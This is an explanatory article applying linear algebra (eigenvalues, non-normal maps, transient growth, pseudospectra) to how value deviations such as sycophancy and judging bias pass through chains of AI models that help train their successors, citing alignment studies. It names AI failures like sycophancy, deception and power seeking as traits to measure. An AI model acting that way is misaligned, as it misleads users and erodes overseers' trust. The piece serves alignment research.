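# Temporary growth of value deviations in stable chains of AI models

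## What is a value transmission map, and what do its eigenvalues promise?

AI developers increasingly use one model to help build the next. The older model may write training examples, rank candidate answers or design the training method, and any of these can pass its faults to its successor. A value transmission map is a mathematical model of that inheritance. Its input is a list of the ways in which one generation's values depart from the intended ones, and its output is the same list for the next generation. Linear algebra gives a test for whether these departures die out over many generations. They do if every eigenvalue of the map (a number that measures how strongly the map stretches or shrinks one direction) has size below one. The test covers only the long run, so in a chain of models that passes it, departures may still grow for a while before they shrink. This effect is called transient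 growth and is well known in fluid mechanics and control theory.

### Models that help build their successors

A chain is a sequence of models in which each one produces data, judgements or training methods for the next. Parts of such chains already exist. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Anthropic explained that Claude uses this text to write synthetic conversations and responses and to rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train future versions. By August 2026, Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level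 prompt while humans supervise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a single link. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. These figures measure how far the successor's failures fell, but a transmission map requires measuring how much of Sonnet 5's own failings would turn up in Opus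 4.8.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) extend the single link to a sequence. In their sketch, Agent N and a team of human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1 and assemble the evidence that it is safe. Agent N+1 then joins the workforce that does the same for Agent N+2. They focus on undetected honest errors rather than deliberate sabotage. They argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If such an error shapes the next generation's values, what happens to it two, five or ten generations later?

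### Writing a deviation as a vector

Answering this requires expressing values as numbers. We can choose a list of traits that evaluators can score, and could start with the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, which include sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth), concealing uncertainty, deception and power seeking. Subtracting the score that the developers intend from the model's score on each trait gives the deviation, a vector x with one coordinate per trait. The intended scores are the reference point. A coordinate can be negative, for example when a model contradicts its users needlessly instead of flattering them. Overshooting is a practical concern, and Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

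Let x(k) stand for the deviation of generation k, with k = 0 for the model at the head of the chain. The full rule that turns one generation's scores into the next generation's is presumably complicated. Suppose, though, that a model with exactly the intended values would train a successor with exactly the intended values. Close to that point any smooth rule is nearly linear, for the same reason that a smooth curve looks straight under a magnifying glass, and the rule reduces to

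x(k+1) = A x(k).

The transmission map A is a square matrix, or table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of trait i that the next generation acquires for each unit of trait j in the present one. Applying the rule k times gives x(k) = Aᵏ x(0), so the powers of A determine how any initial deviation x(0) changes along the chain.

Suppose two traits, sycophancy and overconfidence, each pass on 0.7 of their own deviation to the next model and add 0.2 of it to the other trait. The rows of A are then (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). A model with one unit of excess sycophancy and no excess overconfidence has the deviation (1, 0). Its successor has (0.7, 0.2), and the model after that has (0.53, 0.28).

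The numbers are invented, but the off-diagonal 0.2s represent a real effect, in which a change in one trait affects another. Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 address all ten failures jointly because fixing one can worsen another. Their point concerns deliberate interventions, and inheritance from model to model might work differently. Still, it is a reason to doubt that each trait passes down the chain independently. If each did, we could use a separate decay rate for each trait instead of a matrix.

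The linear rule rests on four assumptions:

- Deviations are small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.
- The same map A serves every generation, and no generation adds fresh errors of its own.
- The list of traits is meaningful. A trait that the evaluators left out may be feeding one that they measure, and then A will give wrong predictions.
- The reference point is itself good. A chain that settles on badly chosen values has converged perfectly well, on the wrong thing.

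Later sections drop the restriction to small deviations and let the map change along the chain. The mathematics cannot provide a good list of traits or a good reference point.

### Length, norm and eigenvalues

To say whether a deviation grows or shrinks, we need a single number for its size. The usual choice is its length ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero.

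The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the length of any vector when applied once. For a transmission map, this means that no deviation, whatever its mix of traits, can grow by more than that factor from one model to the next. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (Caravelli, 2025) lists several other ways to measure vectors and matrices, such as by the largest single coordinate. Using ordinary length is a convention, and a different one can change whether a deviation counts as having grown.

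An eigenvector of A is a vector that A only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. In the example, A turns (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. It also turns (1, −1) into (0.5, −0.5), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. This means that if a model is equally too sycophantic and too overconfident, nine tenths of the deviation reaches the next generation. If the two deviations are equal in size but opposite in sign, half does. When a matrix has complex eigenvalues, a deviation swings between traits from one generation to the next, and the modulus of the eigenvalue (its distance from zero in the complex plane) gives the underlying rate of decay or growth.

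The spectral radius of A, ρ(A), is the largest modulus among its eigenvalues. All eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle exactly when ρ(A) is below one.

How fast is the decay? Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9, a fraction 0.9ᵏ of the deviation remains after k generations. Setting 0.9ᵏ equal to one half gives k = ln 2 / ln(1/0.9) = 0.693 / 0.105, or about 6.6 generations. The half-life lengthens quickly as the eigenvalue approaches one:

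| Eigenvalue | Generations to halve | Left after 5 generations | Left after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 95% | 82% |

An eigenvalue of 0.99 meets the stability condition, but more than four fifths of the original deviation remains after twenty generations. This is the benign case, in which the deviation lies along one eigenvector and can only shrink.

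### Eventual decay and step-by-step contraction

All the eigenvalues of a stable map A lie inside the unit circle, so Aᵏ tends to zero as k grows and every deviation eventually dies out. Conversely, if every deviation dies out, all the eigenvalues lie inside the circle. This eigenvalue condition guarantees eventual decay but sets no limit on how long the decay takes.

The other statement is that the map is a contraction in the chosen norm, meaning that ‖A‖ is below one. Every deviation then shrinks in each generation, starting with the first. If the norm is 0.9, each step removes at least a tenth of the deviation.

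If A is a contraction (‖A‖ < 1), deviations eventually decay (ρ(A) < 1). This is because A stretches each eigenvector by the modulus of its eigenvalue, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector, so ρ(A) cannot exceed ‖A‖. The converse is false, since a matrix can have a spectral radius of 0.9 and a norm of 5.

If a map is normal, its norm, measured in the ordinary length, equals its spectral radius. A map A is normal if it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Caravelli gives the equivalent test that A and its conjugate transpose have the same product in either order. Any deviation can be split into pieces along the eigenvectors, and the map multiplies each piece by its own eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue has modulus above 0.9, no piece keeps more than 0.9 of its length. Because the pieces are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared length of the whole the sum of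 the squared lengths of the pieces, so the whole keeps no more than 0.9 of its length either.

The two-trait example is normal, since its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Starting from (1, 0), the length of the deviation falls at every step, from 1 to 0.73, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.47. Overconfidence, however, rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30 before falling in the fourth generation. An evaluator who tracked only that trait would see it worsen for three generations while the total deviation shrank. A rise in one score is therefore weak evidence on its own that the deviation as a whole is growing.

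The Pythagoras argument fails when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, and the eigenvalues then no longer determine what happens before the limit. Caravelli summarises the difference by saying that the spectral radius entirely governs the long-run behaviour of normal maps, whereas non-normal maps can show transient growth even when every eigenvalue is in the stable region. The two-trait map had no transient growth only because its coupling was symmetric, with sycophancy increasing overconfidence exactly as strongly as overconfidence increased sycophancy. Nothing in how developers train models obviously enforces this symmetry.

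### What the limit leaves open

Writers on AI alignment have mostly argued about where chains end up. Paul Christiano took the hopeful view in *Corrigibility* (2017). He argued that an AI that supports human correction and grasps its overseer's preferences even approximately will prefer to build successors that share those preferences better, so near misses lie in a "broad basin of attraction" and are corrected over time. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) disputes this picture but grants that it motivates much of practical alignment research. Others fear that errors accumulate instead. Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder, warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound as AI systems come to build AI systems. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out the Alignment Drift Hypothesis in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), but judged it probably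 false of current models.

Near the reference point, the hope that value deviations die out over generations corresponds to a spectral radius below one. The fear that they build up corresponds to a spectral radius above one, or to new errors that arrive faster than the map removes them. In transient growth, deviations grow over the first several generations, as feared, but eventually die out because the spectral radius is below one.

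Those generations matter because developers deploy models from the middle of the chain, and give them research to do, without waiting for the limit. They also matter for Christiano's argument, in which self-correction continues unless drift becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. Whether a chain stays below that threshold depends on its largest deviation, which the eigenvalues alone do not determine for a non-normal map.

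Actual chains are short. The longest lineage in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one of a few experiments that build chains on purpose, has ten trained generations. We can learn little about a chain of five or twenty models from a theorem about infinitely many generations. Even if every eigenvalue of the map lies inside the unit circle, we still need to know how far the models in between can stray from the intended values, and for how many generations.

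## How can a deviation grow when every eigenvalue is below one?

Suppose each model in a chain ranks candidate answers to train the next. The first model gives good answers but ranks flattering ones slightly too high. The second model trains on those rankings and becomes somewhat sycophantic. This is a one-way coupling, because the second model's sycophancy has little effect on how it ranks answers for the third. The judging bias is the upstream deviation, since it feeds the sycophancy. The sycophancy is the expressed deviation, which evaluators observe in the model's answers. Even if each deviation would fade on its own from one model to the next, their combined size can grow for several generations.

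### One trait feeding another

Let the first coordinate be sycophancy, the expressed deviation, and the second be judging bias, the upstream one. Let the rows of A be (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8). Each model passes on 0.9 of its sycophancy and 0.8 of its judging bias to the next. Each unit of judging bias also adds one unit of sycophancy to the next model, while the zero in the lower row means that sycophancy adds nothing to judging bias. These numbers are invented, and a coupling of 1 is strong.

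When a matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, here 0.9 and 0.8. The coupling does not affect them, so the chain would pass the stability test whether the coupling was 0 or 1,000.

Start from (0, 1), a model with one unit of judging bias and no sycophancy. The bias that remains after k generations is 0.8ᵏ. To find the sycophancy, we add up what every earlier model contributed. Generation j adds 0.8ʲ units to its successor, and 0.9 of that amount survives each of the k − 1 − j steps that follow. The contributions form a geometric series, and their sum is

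(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 10(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ).

The table compares this map with the uncoupled map whose rows are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), which has the same eigenvalues. Both start from the same point.

| Generation | Expressed deviation, coupled | Total size, coupled | Total size, uncoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.82 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 2.23 | 0.51 |
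| 4 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

With the coupling, the deviation nearly triples by generation 6 and does not fall below its starting size until generation 22. Without the coupling, only a quarter of the deviation is left by generation 6. The last column also shows the upstream deviation, the judging bias, under both maps. This bias shrinks by a fifth each generation, even while it is making sycophancy grow.

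The climb stops when the inflow no longer covers the losses. In generation 5 the remaining bias adds 0.33 units of sycophancy to the next model, and a tenth of the existing 2.63 units drops out, so sycophancy rises. In generation 6 the bias adds 0.26 units and 0.27 drop out. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, work through the same kind of map and give a formula for the peak. If the expressed trait keeps a fraction a of itself and the upstream trait a smaller fraction b, the expressed deviation peaks near

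k = ln(ln b / ln a) / ln(a/b),

which is 6.4 here. The strength of the coupling does not appear in the formula. Doubling it doubles the height of the peak and leaves its date unchanged.

### A cancellation that comes undone

The same growth has a geometric explanation. One eigenvector of A is (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9. The other is (−10, 1), with eigenvalue 0.8, since A turns it into (−8, 0.8). The lines through these two vectors are only 5.7 degrees apart. In the symmetric example of the previous section, the eigenvectors were at right angles.

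Splitting the start along the eigenvectors gives

(0, 1) = (10, 0) + (−10, 1).

A deviation of length 1 is therefore the sum of two pieces about ten times as long, which point in almost opposite directions and nearly cancel. The map shrinks both pieces every generation, but the second shrinks faster. After one generation they are (9, 0) and (−8, 0.8), which add up to (1, 0.8). After six they are about (5.31, 0) and (−2.62, 0.26), which add up to (2.69, 0.26). The second piece now offsets only about half of the first. Pieces at right angles cannot offset each other, which is why the Pythagoras argument excludes growth for a normal map.

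This also explains why the deviation is slow to shrink back. Once the second piece has nearly vanished, the deviation follows the first piece, whose length is 10 × 0.9ᵏ. This length falls by a tenth each generation, so it takes about 22 generations to go from 10 to 1. The coupling doesn't change the eventual decay factor of 0.9, but the deviation reaches any given low level about 22 generations later than a unit deviation along the slower eigenvector would.

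Two maps with the same eigenvalues can change the length of a deviation very differently. *What makes ecological systems reactive?* (Snyder, 2010) gives two 2 × 2 matrices that both have the eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.5. One always shrinks a deviation to 0.95 of its length or less in a single step, while the other, whose eigenvectors are less than one degree apart, can stretch it by a factor of 28.7.

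### How strong must the coupling be?

The question has an exact answer for two traits. The map A has rows (a, c) and (0, b), where a and b have absolute values below one and c is the coupling. The squared length of Ax is xᵀAᵀAx, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Because AᵀA is symmetric, it has orthogonal eigenvectors, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest factor by which A can multiply a squared length. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, so the largest singular value equals the norm ‖A‖.

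Call the two singular values s₁ and s₂. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries of A, which is a² + b² + c². Their product is the modulus of the determinant, |ab|. Multiplying out, we get

(1 − s₁²)(1 − s₂²) = 1 − (a² + b² + c²) + a²b² = (1 − a²)(1 − b²) − c².

Since |ab| is below one, s₁ and s₂ cannot both exceed one. The left side is therefore negative exactly when one of them does, and so some deviation grows if and only if

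c² > (1 − a²)(1 − b²).

Saiprasad and colleagues reach the same threshold by solving for the coupling at which the largest singular value equals one. If no deviation can grow in one step, none can grow in later generations either, because each step applies the same map.

| Persistence of the two traits (a, b) | Coupling above which some deviation grows |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.36 |
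| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 0.02 |

If a chain halves each deviation in every generation, deviations can grow only when the coupling exceeds 0.75. If it removes only 1%, a coupling of just over 0.02 is enough. Snyder generalizes this to maps of any size. To rule out growth, the norm must be at most one, but it can't be smaller than the spectral radius. The range of norms that rule out growth therefore shrinks as the spectral radius approaches one. Snyder compares such a system to something tethered by a weak rubber band, which a flick can send a long way before the band pulls it back.

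Weak couplings act slowly, though. With a and b at 0.99 and a coupling of 0.05, well above the threshold, a pure upstream deviation of 1 takes about a hundred generations to produce an expressed deviation of 1.85. After ten generations, its total size has grown by about 1%, and the worst possible mix of the two traits has grown by only 16%. A weak coupling therefore matters less in a chain of realistic length than the threshold alone suggests.

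A deviation can also grow when the coupling runs both ways. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (Sornette, Saiprasad and Troude, 2026) uses a family of maps that includes the symmetric example from the previous section, with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). Multiplying one of the two couplings by a number and dividing the other by the same number gives the other maps in the family and keeps the eigenvalues at 0.9 and 0.5. The paper's threshold for growth requires the square of the difference between the couplings to exceed (1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.5²), so the difference must be greater than 0.38. This happens once the couplings reach about 0.46 in one direction and 0.09 in the other. With couplings of 1 and 0.04, a unit of upstream deviation grows to 1.57 by generation 3.

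An imbalance between the two directions is enough to cause temporary growth if it is large compared with the damping. A small imbalance makes the map non-normal but causes no growth. In the worked example, reducing the coupling from 1 to 0.2 puts it below the growth threshold of 0.26. The eigenvectors are still far from orthogonal and judging bias still produces some sycophancy, but the total size of a deviation can only fall.

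### Reactivity

Ecologists call a stable equilibrium reactive if some small disturbance, such as the arrival of a few extra predators, at first moves the system further away from it. *Reactivity of communities at equilibrium and periodic orbits* (Lutscher and Wang, 2020) traces the idea to work by Neubert and Caswell in 1997. For systems that change in discrete steps, as a chain of models does, *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics* (Verdy and Caswell, 2008) defines reactivity as the natural logarithm of the largest singular value. Reactivity is positive when some deviation grows in the first generation and negative when all of them shrink.

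In the worked example, the largest singular value is 1.49, so the reactivity is about 0.40. Verdy and Caswell also show that the fastest-growing starting deviation is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue. Here that is (0.54, 0.84), a mixture of sycophancy and judging bias. It grows by 49% in one generation, compared with 28% for pure judging bias, because most of the existing sycophancy persists while the judging bias adds more.

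The starting deviation that grows most depends on how many generations we consider. Over six generations it is (0.19, 0.98), almost pure judging bias, and it grows by a factor of 2.76. An evaluator who looked for the most dangerous deviation by training one successor would therefore choose a different mixture from one who trained six in sequence. Judging bias, the upstream trait, matters more over a longer horizon because it has more generations in which to add to the expressed trait.

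Reactivity describes a worst case, and a reactive map need not enlarge every deviation. Lutscher and Wang show that different starts under one map may grow at once, grow after a delay or only decay. All three happen in the worked example:

- From (0, 1), the deviation grows immediately.
- From (1, 0), it only decays.
- From (−1, 2), a model that flatters too little but has a strong judging bias, its size first falls from 2.24 to 1.94 and then rises to 4.91 in generation 7.

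Deviations in about 57% of all directions grow in the first generation. This share, like reactivity, depends on the units evaluators use to score the traits.

A normal map with all eigenvalues inside the unit circle is never reactive, but a non-normal one can be reactive or not. *Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) makes the same point with a small matrix from a continuous-time system. Showing that a transmission map is non-normal would therefore not be enough to show that deviations grow under it.

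Snyder shows that the largest singular value of a matrix is at least as large as its largest entry in absolute value. So even if we know only part of the map A, finding a single coupling above one in absolute value is enough to show that some deviation grows. Snyder finds no such guarantee for systems that change continuously, and suggests that they can correct a strong effect before it has moved the population far, while a species that reproduces in yearly pulses cannot. A chain of models resembles the pulsed species in this respect, because each coupling acts over a whole generation before the next model appears.

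### Growth that starts late

The condition on c determines whether any mixture of traits can grow. Growth requires stronger coupling if an experimenter seeds only the upstream trait, and Saiprasad and colleagues calculate that threshold separately. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, some mixture grows once the coupling exceeds 0.26, but a purely upstream deviation never exceeds its starting size unless the coupling is above 0.36.

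A deviation that later grows may shrink first. At a coupling of 0.5, the total size starts at 1, falls to 0.94 in generation 1, rises to 1.06 in generation 2 and peaks at 1.37 in generation 6. It falls at first because the shrinking judging bias reduces the total by more than the new sycophancy adds. A developer who trained only one successor and found a smaller total deviation might conclude that the process was correcting itself.

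Longer sequences of couplings increase the delay. For example, each of three traits might keep 0.8 of itself, while the third feeds the second and the second feeds the first, both with a coupling of 1. The matrix has 0.8 on its diagonal, 1 just above it and 0 elsewhere, so all three eigenvalues are 0.8. The third trait might be a fault in how a model designs training methods, which affects how its successor judges answers, which affects how the model after that behaves.

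Start with one unit of the third trait and nothing else. The first trait then stands at

½ k(k − 1) × 0.8ᵏ⁻²

in generation k. The factor ½ k(k − 1) counts the ways to choose the two generations in which the deviation moves from one trait to the next, and 0.8 is the loss in each of the remaining steps.

| Generation | First trait | Second trait | Third trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
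| 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 2.05 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 6.14 | 1.97 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 7.55 | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 7.55 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 3.42 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The deviation in the first trait is zero in generations 0 and 1, so an evaluator who measured only that trait would pass both models. It peaks at about 7.5 in generations 9 and 10 and is still above 3 in generation 20. The largest singular value of this map is 1.62, so no deviation can grow by more than 62% in one generation. The large peak comes from moderate growth repeated over several generations, which can't be inferred from the singular value alone.

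Here the three eigenvalues are equal and the matrix has only one eigenvector direction, so we cannot split the starting deviation into cancelling pieces as before. This is the limiting case of the earlier geometry, in which the eigenvectors have moved so close together that they merge. The growth does not depend on the eigenvalues being exactly equal, since a slight change to the diagonal entries would separate them while barely altering the table.

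### Why watching the seeded trait can miss the growth

Suppose an experimenter gives the first model in a chain excess sycophancy and tracks sycophancy through later generations. In the worked example, the chain starts at (1, 0) and the readings are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. If the experimenter instead adds and tracks judging bias, the readings are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. Both experiments show steady decay, although the map can nearly triple a deviation. The growth appears only if the experimenter adds judging bias to the first model and measures sycophancy in later generations.

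Every stable chain without suppression has this blind spot. If no entry of A is negative, so that no trait suppresses another, a trait seeded on its own stays below its starting level in every later generation, however much the other traits grow. Suppose instead that the trait returned after k generations to g times its starting level, with g at least one. With no negative entries to offset this growth, the trait would stand at g² or more times its starting level after 2k generations and g³ or more after 3k. It would never die out, which contradicts stability.

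Suppression removes this guarantee. Snyder's strongly reactive matrix has two negative entries, and one step turns one unit of the first coordinate into about 15. Tracking the seeded trait would show this growth immediately.

Ecologists have met the same measurement problem. In *A generalized definition of reactivity for ecological systems*, Mari, Casagrandi and colleagues (2017) describe how reintroducing a few prey of a locally extinct species can temporarily raise the number of predators that also have other food. The paper gives one test for whether the variables of interest can grow after a disturbance to any part of the system, and another for disturbances to those variables alone. If we disturb and watch a single variable, the second test reduces to that variable's diagonal entry and leaves out every coupling.

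Published experiments on chains of language models have mostly used this narrower design. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, seeded each run with one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or misanthropy, and scored the same trait in the models that followed. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports on chains whose first model preferred owls, and measures only that preference, both in the text and in the models' internal activations. The persistence or decay found in these experiments provides evidence about the diagonal of the map and its powers. The experiments cannot exclude growth through one-way coupling, because they did not measure the other traits.

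Couplings between traits occur in at least one kind of training. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied how one model's preferences can pass to another through unrelated data. They instructed a teacher model to favour a colour, for example emerald, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. They measured how much more likely the student had become to name each of 30 colours. The student of an emerald teacher could shift more towards green than towards emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75%) across colours, animals and cities, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The matrix of gains was generally asymmetric.

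A student that shifted at random among the 30 candidates would favour a trait other than the teacher's about 97% of the time. The observed figure is 75%, so the teacher's own trait does have an advantage. The result still shows that measuring only the seeded trait misses much of what a student acquires. It does not supply the entries of A, because Zhao and Zhong measured changes in log-probability after a single round of training, not the amount passed on per unit of deviation. A preference for green also has no obvious bearing on whether a model's judging bias makes its successor sycophantic.

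## How large can the growth be, and how many generations can it last?

In the worked example of sycophancy and judging bias, the worst deviation grows by a factor of 2.76 over six generations. We can compute that figure exactly because the map has only four entries and we chose them. Mathematicians have also found bounds on the growth that use other information, such as the angles between the eigenvectors or the effect of small changes to the map. Some of these bounds are loose, but they can be used to see why a map allows growth and how close it is to instability.

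### The largest growth in a chain of N generations

The amplification factor ‖Aᵏ‖ is the largest factor by which any deviation can grow between generation 0 and generation k. If a chain stops at generation N, the relevant quantity is the finite-horizon maximum, which is the largest of these factors for k from 0 to N.

To find the starting deviation that grows most over k generations, we compute Aᵏ and take its singular value decomposition, Aᵏ = UΣWᵀ. The columns of U and of W are orthogonal unit vectors, and Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. The column of W that goes with the largest singular value is the deviation we want, and the matching column of U is its direction after k generations. For k = 6 in the worked example, this starting deviation is almost pure judging bias, and six generations later it points along (0.996, 0.093), which is almost pure sycophancy.

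The finite-horizon maximum is 1.49 for a single successor, 2.34 for three generations, 2.71 for five and 2.76 for six or more. After generation six, the amplification factor falls but stays above 1 until generation 21.

In larger maps, the amplification can depend far more on the number of generations. Ransford's *Pseudospectra and Matrix Behaviour* gives a 32 × 32 matrix with 1 in each place just above the diagonal, ¼ just below it and 0 elsewhere. As a transmission map, it would describe 32 traits in a row. Each trait passes its full deviation to the neighbour on one side and a quarter of it to the neighbour on the other, and keeps none. The spectral radius is 0.995, so every deviation eventually dies out. Yet the amplification factor is 9 after 10 generations, about 486,000 after 100 and just over a million after 200. It is still 388 after 2,000 generations and falls to 0.04 by 4,000.

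This map can enlarge a deviation by at most 25% per generation. Over ten generations, the deviation could therefore grow at most about ninefold, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the eventual peak. A short chain can end long before deviations approach a very large theoretical peak. The matrix is an extreme case, with couplings that all push in the same direction along a long row.

The amplification factor also describes only the worst starting deviation. If every starting direction is equally likely, the average squared growth is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of traits. The square root of that average gives a typical growth factor, which is 1.95 in generation 6 of the worked example, compared with 2.76 for the worst case. With 100 traits and one dominant singular value, typical growth would be about a tenth of the worst case. Faults from training may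 not be spread evenly over all directions, so neither figure necessarily applies to a real chain.

If we know A, we should calculate the finite-horizon maximum directly. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly for a hundred traits and twenty generations. The bounds below are more useful for understanding what makes growth possible, or what happens if the entries of A are slightly wrong.

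### A bound from the eigenvectors

The crudest bound on growth after k generations is ‖A‖ᵏ, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a deviation can grow in one generation. In the worked example, this bound allows growth by a factor of 10.9 after six generations and 53 after ten. It rises with every generation because it assumes that each one produces exactly the mixture of traits that grows fastest in the next.

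A better bound uses the eigenvectors. Suppose A has a full set of them. Let V be the matrix whose columns are these eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Then A = VΛV⁻¹. When we multiply A by itself, each V⁻¹ cancels the V that follows it, so

Aᵏ = VΛᵏV⁻¹, and therefore ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ ‖V‖ ‖Λᵏ‖ ‖V⁻¹‖ = κ(V) ρ(A)ᵏ.

The condition number of V is κ(V) = ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖. It equals 1 when the eigenvectors are orthogonal and grows as they approach one another. In *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems*, Embree and Carden (2012) derive the equivalent bound for systems that change continuously.

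The eigenvectors in the worked example are 5.7 degrees apart, which gives κ = 20.05. The table compares both bounds with the true amplification factor.

| Generation | True amplification factor | Bound ‖A‖ᵏ | Bound κρᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 3.30 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 2.76 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 53 | 7.0 |
| 21 | 1.01 | 4,250 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 69,000 | 1.05 |

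The first bound is tighter for the first five generations, and the second is tighter after that. Taking the smaller bound in each generation shows that no deviation ever grows by more than a factor of 10.7. This limit is still almost four times the true maximum.

The condition number also limits how long the growth can last. Once κρᵏ falls below 1, no deviation can be larger than it was at the start. This happens when k exceeds

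ln κ / ln(1/ρ),

which is 28.5 in the worked example. So every deviation must be below its starting size from generation 29 onwards, whereas in fact this happens at generation 22. With the same κ of about 20, the limit would be 4 generations for a spectral radius of 0.5, 13 for 0.8 and 298 for 0.99. Slow decay therefore allows temporary growth to last much longer, even if the eigenvectors are no closer together.

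The slowest-decaying part of the deviation has a length of about 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which gives the correct figure of 22 generations. The bound from κ is about twice as high in late generations because it also allows for combinations of stretching by V and V⁻¹ that never occur.

A large κ allows deviations to grow but does not prove that they do. A coupling of 0.2 is too weak for any deviation to grow, but κ is still 4.2 and the bound allows growth by a factor of 3.8 in the first generation. The map with rows (0.5, 0.01) and (0, 0.5) has only one eigenvector direction, so V has no inverse and κ is infinite. Yet each generation removes at least 49% of every deviation.

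### How small a change could make the chain unstable?

Small changes in the entries of a non-normal map can cause large changes in its eigenvalues. This sensitivity has the same geometric origin as transient growth. It matters for a chain because developers will know the map only approximately and may change their training methods.

For a chosen size ε, the ε-pseudospectrum of A is the set of complex numbers z that are eigenvalues of some matrix A + E with ‖E‖ < ε. There is an equivalent definition in terms of the resolvent, which is the matrix (zI − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A number z is in the ε-pseudospectrum exactly when

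‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ > 1/ε.

The eigenvalues themselves also belong to the set, since the resolvent does not exist there and its norm counts as infinite.

The two definitions agree because each implies the other. Suppose A + E has the eigenvalue z, where E has norm less than ε, and let v be an eigenvector of length 1. Then (zI − A)v = Ev, which is shorter than ε, so the inverse of zI − A stretches Ev by a factor of more than 1/ε. Conversely, suppose the inverse stretches some vector by a factor of more than 1/ε. Then there is a v of length 1 for which w = (zI − A)v is shorter than ε. Let E be the matrix that sends v to w and every vector perpendicular to v to zero. Its norm is the length of w, which is less than ε, and (A + E)v = zv, so z is an eigenvalue of A + E.

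The argument also shows that the size of the smallest change to A that makes z an eigenvalue is the smallest singular value of zI − A. For a stable map, the size of the smallest destabilising change is the minimum of these values over all z on the unit circle. If A has no negative entries, the minimum occurs at z = 1.

The uncoupled map with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 is normal, so its ε-pseudospectrum consists of all points within ε of an eigenvalue. Moving an eigenvalue to 1 therefore takes a change of at least 0.1. The coupled map has the same eigenvalues, but a change of 0.0195 is enough. Suppose each unit of sycophancy in one model adds 0.02 units of judging bias to the next, where before it added none. This change is only slightly larger than 0.0195. The rows of the map are now (0.9, 1) and (0.02, 0.8), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.7.

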